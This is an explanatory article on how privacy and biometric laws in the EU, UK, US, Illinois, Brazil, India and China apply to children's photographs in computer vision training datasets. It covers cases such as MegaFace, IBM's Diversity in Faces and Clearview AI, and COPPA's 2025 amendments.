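# Privacy law and photographs of children in computer vision training data

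## What the law requires before a child's photograph is used

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, including systems that recognise faces, find pedestrians in a camera feed, or draw a picture from a written description. Developers train such a system on a large collection of images, called a dataset, adjusting the system's internal numbers until it does the task well. Most of the largest datasets come from the public web, where people post photographs for other purposes, and many of those photographs show children. Whether a developer may use them depends on privacy and data protection law, which varies by country and was mostly written with other uses of data in mind.

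Suppose a mother photographs her six-year-old daughter blowing out the candles at her birthday party. She posts the picture on a public page so that relatives can see it, with a caption that gives the girl's first name and the town.

### From web page to model

Several parties handle the picture after that. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route for DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers released in 2023. The child is the person the data concern. The mother uploads the picture and usually owns the copyright. A company hosts the page. A nonprofit organisation called Common Crawl saves snapshots of much of the web by scraping, the automated copying of material from public web pages. The builders of CommonPool extracted image addresses and captions from the snapshots for 2014 to 2022, downloaded 16.8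 billion images, filtered them for sexual and toxic content, and removed duplicates.

The DataComp datasets are link datasets, which list image addresses and captions but do not contain the images. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, distributes them, and users had downloaded them about 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that fetches each one from the site where it first appeared. A developer then trains a model on the downloaded copies.

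The mother's only act is posting the picture, and the child does nothing. Nobody who later uses the picture contacts either of them. If she deletes it, the link stops working for new users, but developers keep any copies they have already downloaded. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of 12.8 million entries in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. In the rest, they found children's names and faces, as well as birth certificates, passports and details of children's health.

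The trained model contains numbers that the party photograph helped to set, not the image file itself. Those numbers are sometimes enough to reproduce a training image. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave image generators captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals.

### Why developers want pictures of children

Some developers try to remove every picture of a child from their training data, but many systems have to work on children. A car's braking system trained mostly on pictures of adults must still react to a child, who is shorter, has different proportions, and may be half hidden behind a parked van. Software that estimates age so that websites can turn away underage users is of little use if its training data includes no children near the age limit. Medical researchers also train software to detect signs of genetic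 conditions in children's faces and of developmental disorders in infants' movements, and pictures of adults cannot replace pictures of those patients.

The need for children's photographs is less clear for image generators. A general-purpose generator learns what a classroom or a birthday party looks like from pictures that happen to include children, and its developer seldom needs a picture of any particular child. This matters because most of the legal grounds described below depend on whether the use of the data is necessary. A carmaker can justify needing pictures of children, but it has a weaker case for using scraped ones when it could recruit families and pay them.

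### When a photograph is personal data, and when it is biometric data

The most influential law in this area is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The birthday picture is personal data because relatives, neighbours and teachers would recognise the girl's face. A picture of the back of her head might be too, because of its caption. Under Recital 26, which is also part of the UK GDPR (the version Britain kept after leaving the EU), whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and the technology available. More photographs therefore count as personal data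 as face search gets cheaper, and a crowd scene that was anonymous in practice in 2010 may not be now.

The mother may have no obligations under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity and gives social networking as an example in Recital 18. It is less clear how far the exemption covers a public post. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a woman who had put details of her colleagues on an open web page. The exemption does not extend to the dataset builder or the developer. Each decides why and how to use the personal data for its own purposes, which makes it a controller, the party legally responsible for that use. Publishing only links to the images does not necessarily relieve the builder of this responsibility. CommonPool's curators downloaded the images to filter them, and a caption containing a name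 is itself personal data.

Biometric data are a narrower class with stricter rules. The GDPR defines them as the product of "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. Under Recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that make such identification possible. As the AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics* (2023) points out, this leaves out raw images in a database or on a social network.

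Whether using the same birthday picture involves biometric data therefore depends on what a developer does with it. Teaching a model what candles look like is processing personal data, but running the picture through software that measures the girl's face and stores a face template, a numerical description that lets a computer recognise her again, is processing biometric data. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless one of a list of exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". A developer who scraped the picture may not be able to rely on that exception, because the girl's mother published it, and Hong and colleagues read the exception as covering little beyond people's own deliberate disclosures.

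The special categories in Article 9 include health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not childhood, although Hong and colleagues list information about children among them. A picture of a child in a hospital bed may come under Article 9 because it reveals something about the child's health. A birthday picture comes under the ordinary rules if no biometric template is made from it.

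### The legal grounds

Those ordinary rules begin with Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six grounds. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. *Building Legal Datasets* (Soh, 2021), a short guide for machine learning researchers, puts informed consent at the centre of data protection law, which overstates its role under the GDPR. A public university may be able to rely on its public task. A company that trains on scraped pictures realistically has to choose between consent and legitimate interests.

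Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and silence does not count. The controller must be able to prove consent, and people can withdraw it at any time. The mother agreed, at most, to the terms of the site where she posted the picture, and she had never heard of the dataset. A builder who wanted her consent would have to find her and ask, then do the same for millions of other families. This is feasible for a study that recruits a few thousand volunteers but not for a web-scale dataset, and few builders of such datasets attempt it.

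A controller that relies on legitimate interests does not need permission. Under Article 6, it needs a lawful interest, the use must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests or rights must not outweigh it, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The later section on Meta covers how regulators strike that balance for children's pictures. Under Recital 47, one strong consideration is whether people could reasonably expect the use when the data were collected. A parent who posted a party picture in 2014 could hardly have expected it to be used in a training set.

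Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age of consent at 16, or as low as 13 where a member state has chosen a lower age. It applies only when the controller relies on consent, does so in connection with an online service, and offers that service directly to a child. A social network that signs up a fourteen-year-old meets all three conditions. A scraper that collects a child's photograph meets none, since it neither offers the child a service nor asks for consent. Outside Article 8, the GDPR sets no age at which children can consent for themselves and leaves the question to national law on children's legal capacity. A scraped photograph of a seventeen-year-old is also not free to use just because its subject is past the Article 8 age.

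Recital 38 of the GDPR says that "Children merit specific protection with regard to their personal data" because they may know less about the risks and their rights. It lists marketing, profiling and services offered directly to a child as particular concerns. The list does not include training a model, but it is not exhaustive. Recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own, so Recital 38 matters mostly in the legitimate interests balancing test.

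Controllers that have a legal ground must also comply with Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires them to collect data for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes need, and be open with the people concerned. Collecting billions of images because they might prove useful is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The GDPR gives research some relief by treating further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

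This part of the law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. They did accept a new Article 88bis, which would name legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI.

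The dispute is over the effect of the naming. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' interests would in effect prevail automatically, over people who were never their customers and for data decades old. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads the same article as keeping the balancing test, because the test is part of the ground the article refers to. If that reading is right, the words about children in Article 6 still apply. However, the right to object looks weaker than it did at the start. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission's draft included an unconditional right to object, but noyb says the agreed text refers to the existing, more limited right in Article 21. Either version would do little for a mother who does not know that her picture is in a dataset. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to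 settle its position in February 2027.

### Seven laws compared

Other countries have different rules. The table shows how seven laws apply to a scraped photograph. The British maximum penalty comes from *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), the part of the UK's Data Protection Act that covers penalties.

| Law | Age limit | Who may consent | Publicly available pictures | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
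| EU: GDPR | Under 16 for consent to online services; states may lower it to 13 | Holder of parental responsibility | No exemption | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK: UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Under 13 for consent to online services | Holder of parental responsibility | No exemption | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
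| US federal: Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its rule | Under 13 | Parent, by a verifiable method | Outside the rule unless an online service collected them from a child | $53,088 per violation (2025 level) |
| Illinois: Biometric Information Privacy Act | None stated | The person or a legally authorised representative, in writing | Photographs are outside the Act; scans of face geometry are inside it | Damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater |
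| Brazil: General Data Protection Law (LGPD) | Under 12 for children; 12 to 17 for adolescents | One parent or the legal guardian, for children | Inside the law; users must respect the purpose and good faith of the original publication | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Under 18 | Parent or lawful guardian, by a verifiable method | Outside the Act if the person concerned made them public | ₹2.5 billion; ₹2 billion for breach of the duties on children |
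| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Under 14 | Parent or other guardian | Usable within a reasonable scope unless the person refuses | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

In the EU, a breach of Article 8, the one article devoted to children's consent, carries only the lower maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of turnover. Breaches of the general principles, the legal grounds and Article 9 carry the higher maximum, so a company that scrapes children's pictures without a legal ground risks a larger fine than a social network that fails to check with parents. Anyone who suffers damage from a breach, including distress and other non-material harm, can also claim compensation from the controller.

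The American federal rule is strict about the data it covers. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) notes that photographs count as personal information and lists accepted ways of obtaining a parent's permission, including signed forms, payment card checks, video calls and government identity documents. But the rule covers only data that an online service collects *from* a child, and the birthday picture is data *about* a child that came from her mother. US state privacy laws often exclude public material too. Hong and colleagues describe partial exemptions for such material in California and Oregon, and note that the GDPR has none.

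India sets the highest age in the table, 18, and its Act has no general ground of legitimate interests. Unless a use is on the Act's short list of permitted uses, a company needs consent, which for anyone under 18 must be a parent's verifiable consent. The Act also bans tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising directed at children. These duties are not yet in force. The government notified the detailed rules in November 2025, and the main obligations, including parental consent, take effect eighteen months later, in May 2027. The definitions and the provisions setting up the enforcement body, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately.

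India's Act does not apply to data that the "data principal", its term for the person concerned, has made public, and when that person is a child, the term includes the parents. A picture of a child's party that the mother put on an open page may therefore fall outside the Act, while one that a neighbour posted would still be covered. This reading is arguable and untested. If it is right, India's high age limit would protect children least on their parents' own pages, where scrapers find much of their material.

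Chinese law classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. A company may handle it only when it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and it must get a parent's consent and set special handling rules. As in India, companies cannot rely on a general ground of legitimate interests. A separate provision lets companies use information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, but requires consent where the use would have a major effect on the person. It is unclear from the statute which provision governs a public picture of a six-year-old, so a cautious developer would assume the stricter one. Soh adds that the Chinese law, like the GDPR, can reach organisations outside the country, but has no research exemption comparable to the European one.

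## Flickr photographs in face recognition datasets and the Illinois biometric law

Face recognition researchers were collecting family photographs from the web years before CommonPool existed. Their richest source was Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004. Several of the lawsuits that followed relied on the Illinois law in the table above.

### The Flickr collection

Flickr encouraged its users to post pictures under Creative Commons licences. These standard licences, written by a nonprofit of the same name, let anyone reuse a picture on certain conditions, such as giving credit or not using it commercially. The artist Adam Harvey, who traces the origins of face datasets, writes in *MegaFace* (2021) that Flickr gave such pictures unlimited free hosting and held more than 100 million of them by 2010.

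In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a collection called YFCC100M. It contained 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos, all uploaded between 2004 and 2014, according to *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015). The photographs came from 578,268 accounts, according to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015). "Baby" and "family" were among the most common tags. Thomee and colleagues called the collection "free and legal to use" on copyright grounds, since every item had a Creative Commons licence, and about 32% of the items allowed commercial use.

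Yahoo did not notify the users. It distributed links and descriptions instead of image files. David Shamma, who helped create the collection, later told reporters that this was meant as a safeguard, since a picture would disappear from the collection when its owner deleted it or made it private. As with CommonPool, this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Thomee and colleagues were also uploading the photographs to cloud storage so that the collection would stay intact for years.

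### MegaFace

By 2015 the best face recognition programs had almost perfect scores on the standard test, which used 13,000 news photographs, mostly of celebrities. Researchers at the University of Washington suspected that the test was too easy and built a harder one, described in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015). In it, a program is given a photograph of a person and has to find another photograph of the same person among photographs of strangers. Programs that found the right person more than 95% of the time with ten strangers did so only 35% to 75% of the time with a million.

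The researchers took the photographs of strangers from Flickr. They went through about 500,000 accounts in YFCC100M, taking one photograph at a time from each, until they had 1,027,060 photographs of roughly 690,000 people. They opened the test to other groups on 30 September 2015, and more than 100 registered. In early results, people under 20 were harder to recognise than adults, possibly because the programs had been trained on few photographs of people that age.

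A second release, in 2017, was for training and needed several pictures of each person. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) write in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* that they returned to Flickr because other public datasets consisted mostly of celebrities, few of whom are children. The Flickr faces were unlabelled, but a single account usually shows the same few people, so existing software could sort them by person. The researchers found 40 million faces in 130,154 accounts, turned each face into a list of 1,024 numbers, and grouped faces from the same account whose numbers were close together. They dropped any group with fewer than three pictures.

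That left 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, or about seven pictures each. Age-estimation software indicated that a typical person's pictures spanned 12 years, though errors in the software probably inflate that figure. The sorting step matters legally because the lists of numbers it used are face templates, and the researchers had computed one for each of the 40 million faces, including those they later discarded.

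### Diversity in Faces

IBM announced its own collection, Diversity in Faces, in January 2019, with the stated aim of fairness. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared existing datasets and found that most had few young or old faces. Children aged three and under made up 1% of the faces or less in five of the six datasets with a figure for that age group. A system trained on such data is likely to make more mistakes on children.

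IBM's researchers followed the links in YFCC100M and downloaded the pictures that still had a Creative Commons licence. Software found the faces and marked 68 points on each, around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The researchers discarded faces that were small, blurred, turned away or in black and white, leaving about a million. From the points they calculated measurements such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes. Three paid annotators also guessed each person's age and sorted the faces into groups that included 0 to 3, 4 to 12, and 13 to 19.

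The age labels would have made it easy to find and remove the children's faces. But Merler and colleagues selected faces only by colour, size, quality and pose, and leaving out children would have defeated their purpose.

### What reporters found in 2019

NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM's dataset consisted of Flickr photographs. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), many of the photographers had never imagined such a use, and the people in the pictures had not consented. IBM replied that the project was noncommercial research meant to make face recognition more accurate.

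In October 2019 The New York Times published *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (Hill and Krolik, 2019), an investigation of MegaFace. It describes a brother and sister from Evanston, Illinois, whose mother had joined Flickr in 2005, posted pictures of them in Halloween costumes, and more or less forgotten about the account. The older child, by then 19, said, "I wish they would have asked me first". The dataset also included photos of a 15-year-old in Las Vegas as a toddler, because his uncle had posted pictures of a family reunion.

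Hill and Krolik estimated that 6,000 people in MegaFace lived in Illinois, based on the locations users gave in their profiles, or up to 13,000, based on location data attached to the pictures. They did not count how many people in the dataset were children. When they asked for a copy of the dataset, they had access within a minute.

The University of Washington had asked for non-commercial research and educational use only, but Google, Tencent and the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime took part in its challenge. Harvey lists download requests from Europol, the Turkish police, and Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of the face search company Clearview AI.

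### Why a licence is not consent

A Creative Commons licence covers only the copying of a photograph, which the photographer can permit as the copyright owner. The person in the picture usually owns none of the copyright but keeps whatever privacy rights the law gives. The uncle in the Las Vegas case could license his photographs, but he could not consent to face measurement on his nephew's behalf. A parent might have that authority, but choosing a licence from a menu in 2005 is not informed consent to a use that nobody had described.

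Creative Commons' chief executive took the same position the day after the NBC report, writing in *Use and Fair Use* (2019) that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". The chief executive added that American fair use law may allow people to use pictures without any licence. If so, a stricter licence would not have kept a child's picture out of a dataset.

People disagree about whether the dataset builders kept to the licences. Open Future (2023), an organisation that studies open sharing, concluded that the MegaFace case did not seem to involve any breach of licence conditions. Harvey found that 69% of MegaFace's 3.3 million photographs had licences barring commercial use and that the dataset credited none of the photographers. Harvey has the better evidence, at least on credit. Whether the builders complied makes little difference to the children, and crediting the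 photographers might even have made things worse for them. To honour the licences, the university kept an identifier linking each photograph to its Flickr account, and Hill and Krolik used those identifiers to find the families.

### How the Illinois law works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) predates all of these datasets. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Hill and Krolik that the law was prompted by the bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, a payment company that held many people's fingerprints. Legislators worried that the company might sell the fingerprints. No technology company commented on the bill.

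Suppose the mother of the six-year-old girl in the previous section lives in Chicago, and a company copies the birthday picture from her public page. The Act applies once the company's software measures the girl's face, because a "scan of hand or face geometry" is a "biometric identifier", but it does not apply to the picture itself.

Courts have read the phrase "scan of face geometry" broadly. In a review of the cases, *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) found that judges had treated full face templates and simple sets of facial points alike, without seriously asking whether the data could identify anyone. Federal judges in Illinois have also rejected companies' argument that a scan made from a photograph must be exempt because the photograph is. They reasoned that the exemption for information derived from photographs belongs to a separate category, "biometric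 information", while a scan of face geometry is an identifier. Yew and Xiang note the odd consequence that a company that locates faces in order to blur them might also need consent.

Before it collects the scan, the company must give written notice that it is collecting or storing the data, explain in writing the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a signed release, which since 2024 can be electronic. The Act sets no age for signing, so the general Illinois age of majority, 18, applies. A parent or guardian would have to sign for the girl.

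The Illinois Supreme Court's leading decision on the Act concerned a child. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and neither he nor his mother had signed a release. The park argued that the boy had suffered no actual harm. The court held that a violation of his rights under the Act was enough for him to sue.

The Act also requires companies to publish a schedule for destroying the data and to destroy it no later than three years after their last contact with the person. They may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and with a few exceptions they may not disclose it without consent. These duties apply only to private entities, not to state or local government agencies. The University of Washington, a public university, relied on this when Hill and Krolik asked about MegaFace. Companies that downloaded MegaFace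 do not have that defence. According to Harvey, the download included 68 facial points for every face, so a company could obtain face geometry without running its own software.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for the damages in the table above, usually $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Courts can also issue injunctions, although the main orders to delete trained models have come from a federal regulator, as the next section explains. The time limit for suing is five years, but Illinois generally lets a person who was a child at the time of the violation sue until age 20.

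### Counting violations, before and after 2024

The original Act did not say whether a company that scans the same person a hundred times commits one violation or a hundred. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about employees' fingerprints, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In response, the legislature amended the Act, effective 2 August 2024. Repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation, and the person can recover at most once. Repeated disclosure to the same recipient also counts as one violation.

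If a dataset had 1,000 Illinois residents and MegaFace's average of 7.07 pictures per person, a private company that measured every face once would commit 7,070 violations under the old rule and 1,000 under the new one. If the company also gave the measurements to ten other companies, each person could, on a literal reading, recover ten more times, because the limit on disclosure applies to each recipient separately.

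| What the company did | Level of fault | Maximum under the old rule | Maximum under the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured the faces | Negligent | $7.07 million | $1 million |
| Measured the faces | Intentional or reckless | $35.35 million | $5 million |
| Measured the faces and shared the data with ten companies | Negligent | $77.77 million | $11 million |
| Measured the faces and shared the data with ten companies | Intentional or reckless | $388.85 million | $55 million |

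These are upper limits, since the court in *Cothron* described damages as discretionary. The amendment helps a company that keeps the data to itself more than one that publishes a dataset. It also does not limit how many companies people can sue. Lawyers told Hill and Krolik that the combined liability over MegaFace could exceed $1 billion. If each of 13,000 Illinois residents recovered $5,000 once from each company, it would take sixteen companies to reach that figure.

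Most of the dataset cases concern conduct from before 2024, so it matters whether the amendment applies to older claims. On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that it does. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not the standards of liability, and so covers cases that were pending when it took effect. The decision reversed three trial courts, but state judges can still disagree with it. As the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the decision is a prediction of state law, because only the Illinois Supreme Court can finally settle what an Illinois statute means.

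### The suits over Diversity in Faces

Steven Vance, an Illinois resident whose photographs were in IBM's dataset, sued IBM in January 2020. He asked to represent every Illinois resident whose face IBM had measured, which would include the children. IBM tried to have the case dismissed, but in September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago let the main claim go ahead. Yew and Xiang read the ruling to mean that companies need written consent even when the photographs are public and the companies have never dealt with the people in them. The judge had not yet decided whether IBM broke the law, and the suit was still active when Harvey (2021) wrote *IBM Diversity in Faces*.

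In July 2020 Vance and another Illinois resident, Tim Janecyk, sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst, alleging that the companies had obtained the dataset from IBM. Microsoft and Amazon argued that they owed no duty to people they had no relationship with. The federal court in Seattle disagreed, because the Act covers a company that buys, receives or "otherwise" obtains biometric data.

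The court dismissed the claim that Microsoft had profited from the data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that its products gave anyone access to their biometric data. It let the same claim against Amazon proceed, reasoning that the data were so built into Amazon's product that selling the product spread them. Yew and Xiang find the distinction hard to defend, because both companies had probably used the pictures in much the same way, as training data.

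Both suits failed in October 2022 for a different reason. An Illinois statute normally applies only to conduct that takes place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The judge found that the companies' conduct did not meet this test because people working for Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded and examined the dataset in other states, even though the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there.

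Few dataset builders work in Illinois, which is a serious obstacle for families whose pictures end up in a dataset, though it does not always defeat their claims. In a case about Facebook's photo-tagging feature, a federal appeals court in California thought it reasonable to infer that the Illinois legislature meant to protect people in Illinois even if a company's servers were elsewhere. Facebook settled for $650 million and later deleted more than a billion face templates. That case involved Facebook's own users, whereas MegaFace and Diversity in Faces involved strangers. A later section describes suits that try to apply the Illinois law to old photo archives sold for training.

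### Pupils and Google's school software

A direct relationship also helped the plaintiffs in a case about schoolchildren. In April 2020 Clinton Farwell, an Illinois father, sued Google on behalf of his two children. Their school had given them laptops with Google's education software, and Farwell alleged that Google had created templates of their faces and voices without a parent's written consent. He also relied on the federal children's privacy rule. After proceedings in several courts, Google agreed in 2025 to pay $8.75 million to settle Illinois pupils' claims.

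The pupils had a stronger case on the facts than the people in Diversity in Faces. Google had accounts for the children, who were in Illinois classrooms, and the school could have sent a consent form home. But the Act exempts contractors of state and local government while they are working for it, and a company that supplies public schools can argue that the exemption covers it. The settlement left that question undecided.

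### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Some dataset owners responded to the publicity by taking their collections down. Harvey's research had already led Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University to delete face datasets in 2019, according to KIM, a research group at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design that worked with him. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020, saying that the challenge had met its goals.

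Taking down a dataset does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. According to Harvey, other researchers had made at least three new datasets from MegaFace by 2019: one for estimating age, one for recognising faces in low-resolution footage, and one for reducing bias. Yew and Xiang cite research by Peng showing that pictures can spread even more widely after a dataset is withdrawn, because other researchers' copies still contain them. After Microsoft deleted its MS-Celeb-1M dataset, a cleaned-up version remained a standard training set for academic face recognition for years.

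NtechLab, a Russian company that did well in the MegaFace challenge, told Hill and Krolik that it had deleted the data afterwards and had never used it to train its main algorithm. Outsiders could not verify either claim. A family in Evanston could not have known which of the roughly 300 research groups that worked with MegaFace still held their pictures.

### Clearview AI and the European ban

European regulators have dealt mainly with Clearview AI, a New York company that scraped billions of photographs from public web pages, computed a face template for each face, and sold police forces a search engine that finds other pictures of the same person. Canada's privacy commissioners found in 2021 that its database included children. Some investigators value this because they have used the database to identify child victims of sexual abuse.

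Clearview did not have consent, so under the GDPR it needed another legal ground and an exception to the ban on processing biometric data. Regulators found that it had neither. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

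The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment in the United States, so it settled a group of privacy suits there, many based on the Illinois Act, by giving the people affected a claim to 23% of the company's value.

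Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies regardless of the consent or age of the people pictured. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is well above the GDPR's maximum.

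The ban probably does not cover most training datasets, so the GDPR would govern them. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission took the view that the ban does not apply to collections of faces used only to train or test models, if nobody identifies the people in them. MegaFace would be a borderline case, because it contained no names but grouped the pictures by person and linked each one to a Flickr account.

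## The United States children's privacy rule and orders to delete trained models

The orders to delete trained models come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which relies on two laws. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) allows fines for a first offence. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices towards people of any age, but a first offence normally carries no fine. Either law, both or neither may apply to a company that trains on children's photographs, depending mostly on how it got the pictures.

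### Which services the children's rule covers

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission's regulation under it, the COPPA Rule, took effect in April 2000. The rule applies to operators of websites, apps and other online services that are aimed at children under 13, and to operators who actually know that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The operator of a game for seven-year-olds must treat every visitor as a child. If a service appeals to children but has a mostly older audience, its operator may ask visitors' ages and apply the rule only to those under 13. The operator of a general photo-sharing site has no duties under COPPA until it knows that a user is under 13. The rule does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17.

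The children's privacy rule has treated photographs of children as personal information since 2013. A company whose app lets eight-year-olds decorate pictures of themselves with stickers must therefore tell parents what it collects and why, and get verifiable parental consent, before the app uploads a picture. To verify consent, the company must use a method that reasonably confirms that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can later ask what types of information the company has collected, have it delete the information, and stop any further use. The company must also keep the pictures secure, and it may not make a child give more information than the activity requires.

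Besides the ways of obtaining consent listed in the first section, the rule allows a company to use face recognition to match a picture of the parent's face to the parent's identity document. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the FTC began allowing consent by text message in 2025 if the company follows up with a second message, a letter or a phone call. Companies may use texts and emails only if they do not disclose the child's information to others, so a company that wants to pass the sticker pictures to an outside AI developer needs a stronger method.

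Under the FTC's guidance, a school may consent in the parents' place when a company uses pupils' information only for the school's benefit, which probably excludes training a commercial model. The FTC proposed writing the schools' role into the rule but left it out of the amended rule because the Department of Education was planning to change its own rules on pupils' records (FTC, 2025).

The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA. Parents cannot sue under it and can only complain to a regulator, though parents in Illinois may be able to claim damages under the state's biometric law.

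### Data from a child and data about a child

COPPA covers only information that a service collects *from* a child. It therefore covers the sticker pictures, which the child submits, but not the birthday picture, which the girl's mother posted, even if the pictures show the same girl on the same day.

COPPA probably does not apply to a developer who scrapes the mother's page, because the developer runs no service for children and copies the picture without dealing with the girl.

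The FTC's 2025 notice gives this reading some support. An industry group or company had asked for an exception that would let services collect photographs to estimate a visitor's age without triggering COPPA. The FTC replied that it had not meant to create one (this matters for its 2026 policy statement on age checks, covered in the section on age estimation). It repeated that the rule applies to information collected online from children. If an operator learns a visitor's age from another source, such as a reliable third-party platform, the rule does not count that as collecting personal information. The FTC was discussing ages, not scraping, but if the same reasoning holds for scraping, the rule might not cover a scraper's copy of even a selfie that a ten-year-old posted herself, since the scraper gets it from the platform.

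A court could instead treat copying a child's own post as collection from a child. Scrapers would then find the rule almost impossible to follow. Hong and colleagues point out that the person in a picture may not know it was uploaded, and a CommonPool entry does not show whether a girl, her mother or her school posted the picture. An operator that does not aim its service at children is liable only if it has actual knowledge of a child's age, which helps builders that do not know the ages of the people pictured.

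Knowing that a dataset includes children would not be enough to bring it under COPPA, which covers personal information collected online from children under 13. IBM's age labels showed that Diversity in Faces included young children, but most of the people who posted baby pictures on Flickr were presumably adults.

### The 2025 amendments

The FTC published the amended rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise a person, such as "facial templates" and "faceprints". Photographs of children already counted as personal information, so the change matters most when a company deletes the picture but keeps the template, because the company can no longer argue that it holds no personal information.

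The definition depends on whether the data can be used to recognise someone. The sticker app has to find a child's eyes and nose to place cartoon glasses, but those few points may not be enough to recognise anyone. As the previous section explained, Illinois courts have given that distinction much less weight.

The amended rule also bans companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. A company may keep the information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purpose of the collection, and must then delete it. It must have a written policy that states its purposes for collecting the information, its business need for keeping it and a timetable for deletion. The company must publish this policy in its online privacy notice. It can't keep children's photographs for years in case they become useful for training a future model. Even if it lists training as a purpose,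 it must set a deletion date for the photographs.

The rule requires a company to let parents agree to the collection of their child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC's main statement on AI, in the commentary it published with the rule, is that disclosing a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral and requires consent, as quoted by Data Protection Report. The sticker company would therefore have to let a parent accept the app but refuse the sale of the pictures to an AI developer. It would also have to tell parents who would receive the pictures, or at least what kind of company, and why. The recipients would have to promise in writing to keep the pictures secure.

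### Operators that train their own models

The FTC's statement concerns disclosure to third parties. If the sticker company trains its own face-finding model on the pictures, it doesn't disclose them to anyone, so the requirement for a separate choice does not apply. The company still has to describe the use to parents and get their consent before collecting the pictures. But it can ask one question that covers both the app and the training, and a parent who objects to the training can refuse it only by keeping the child off the app.

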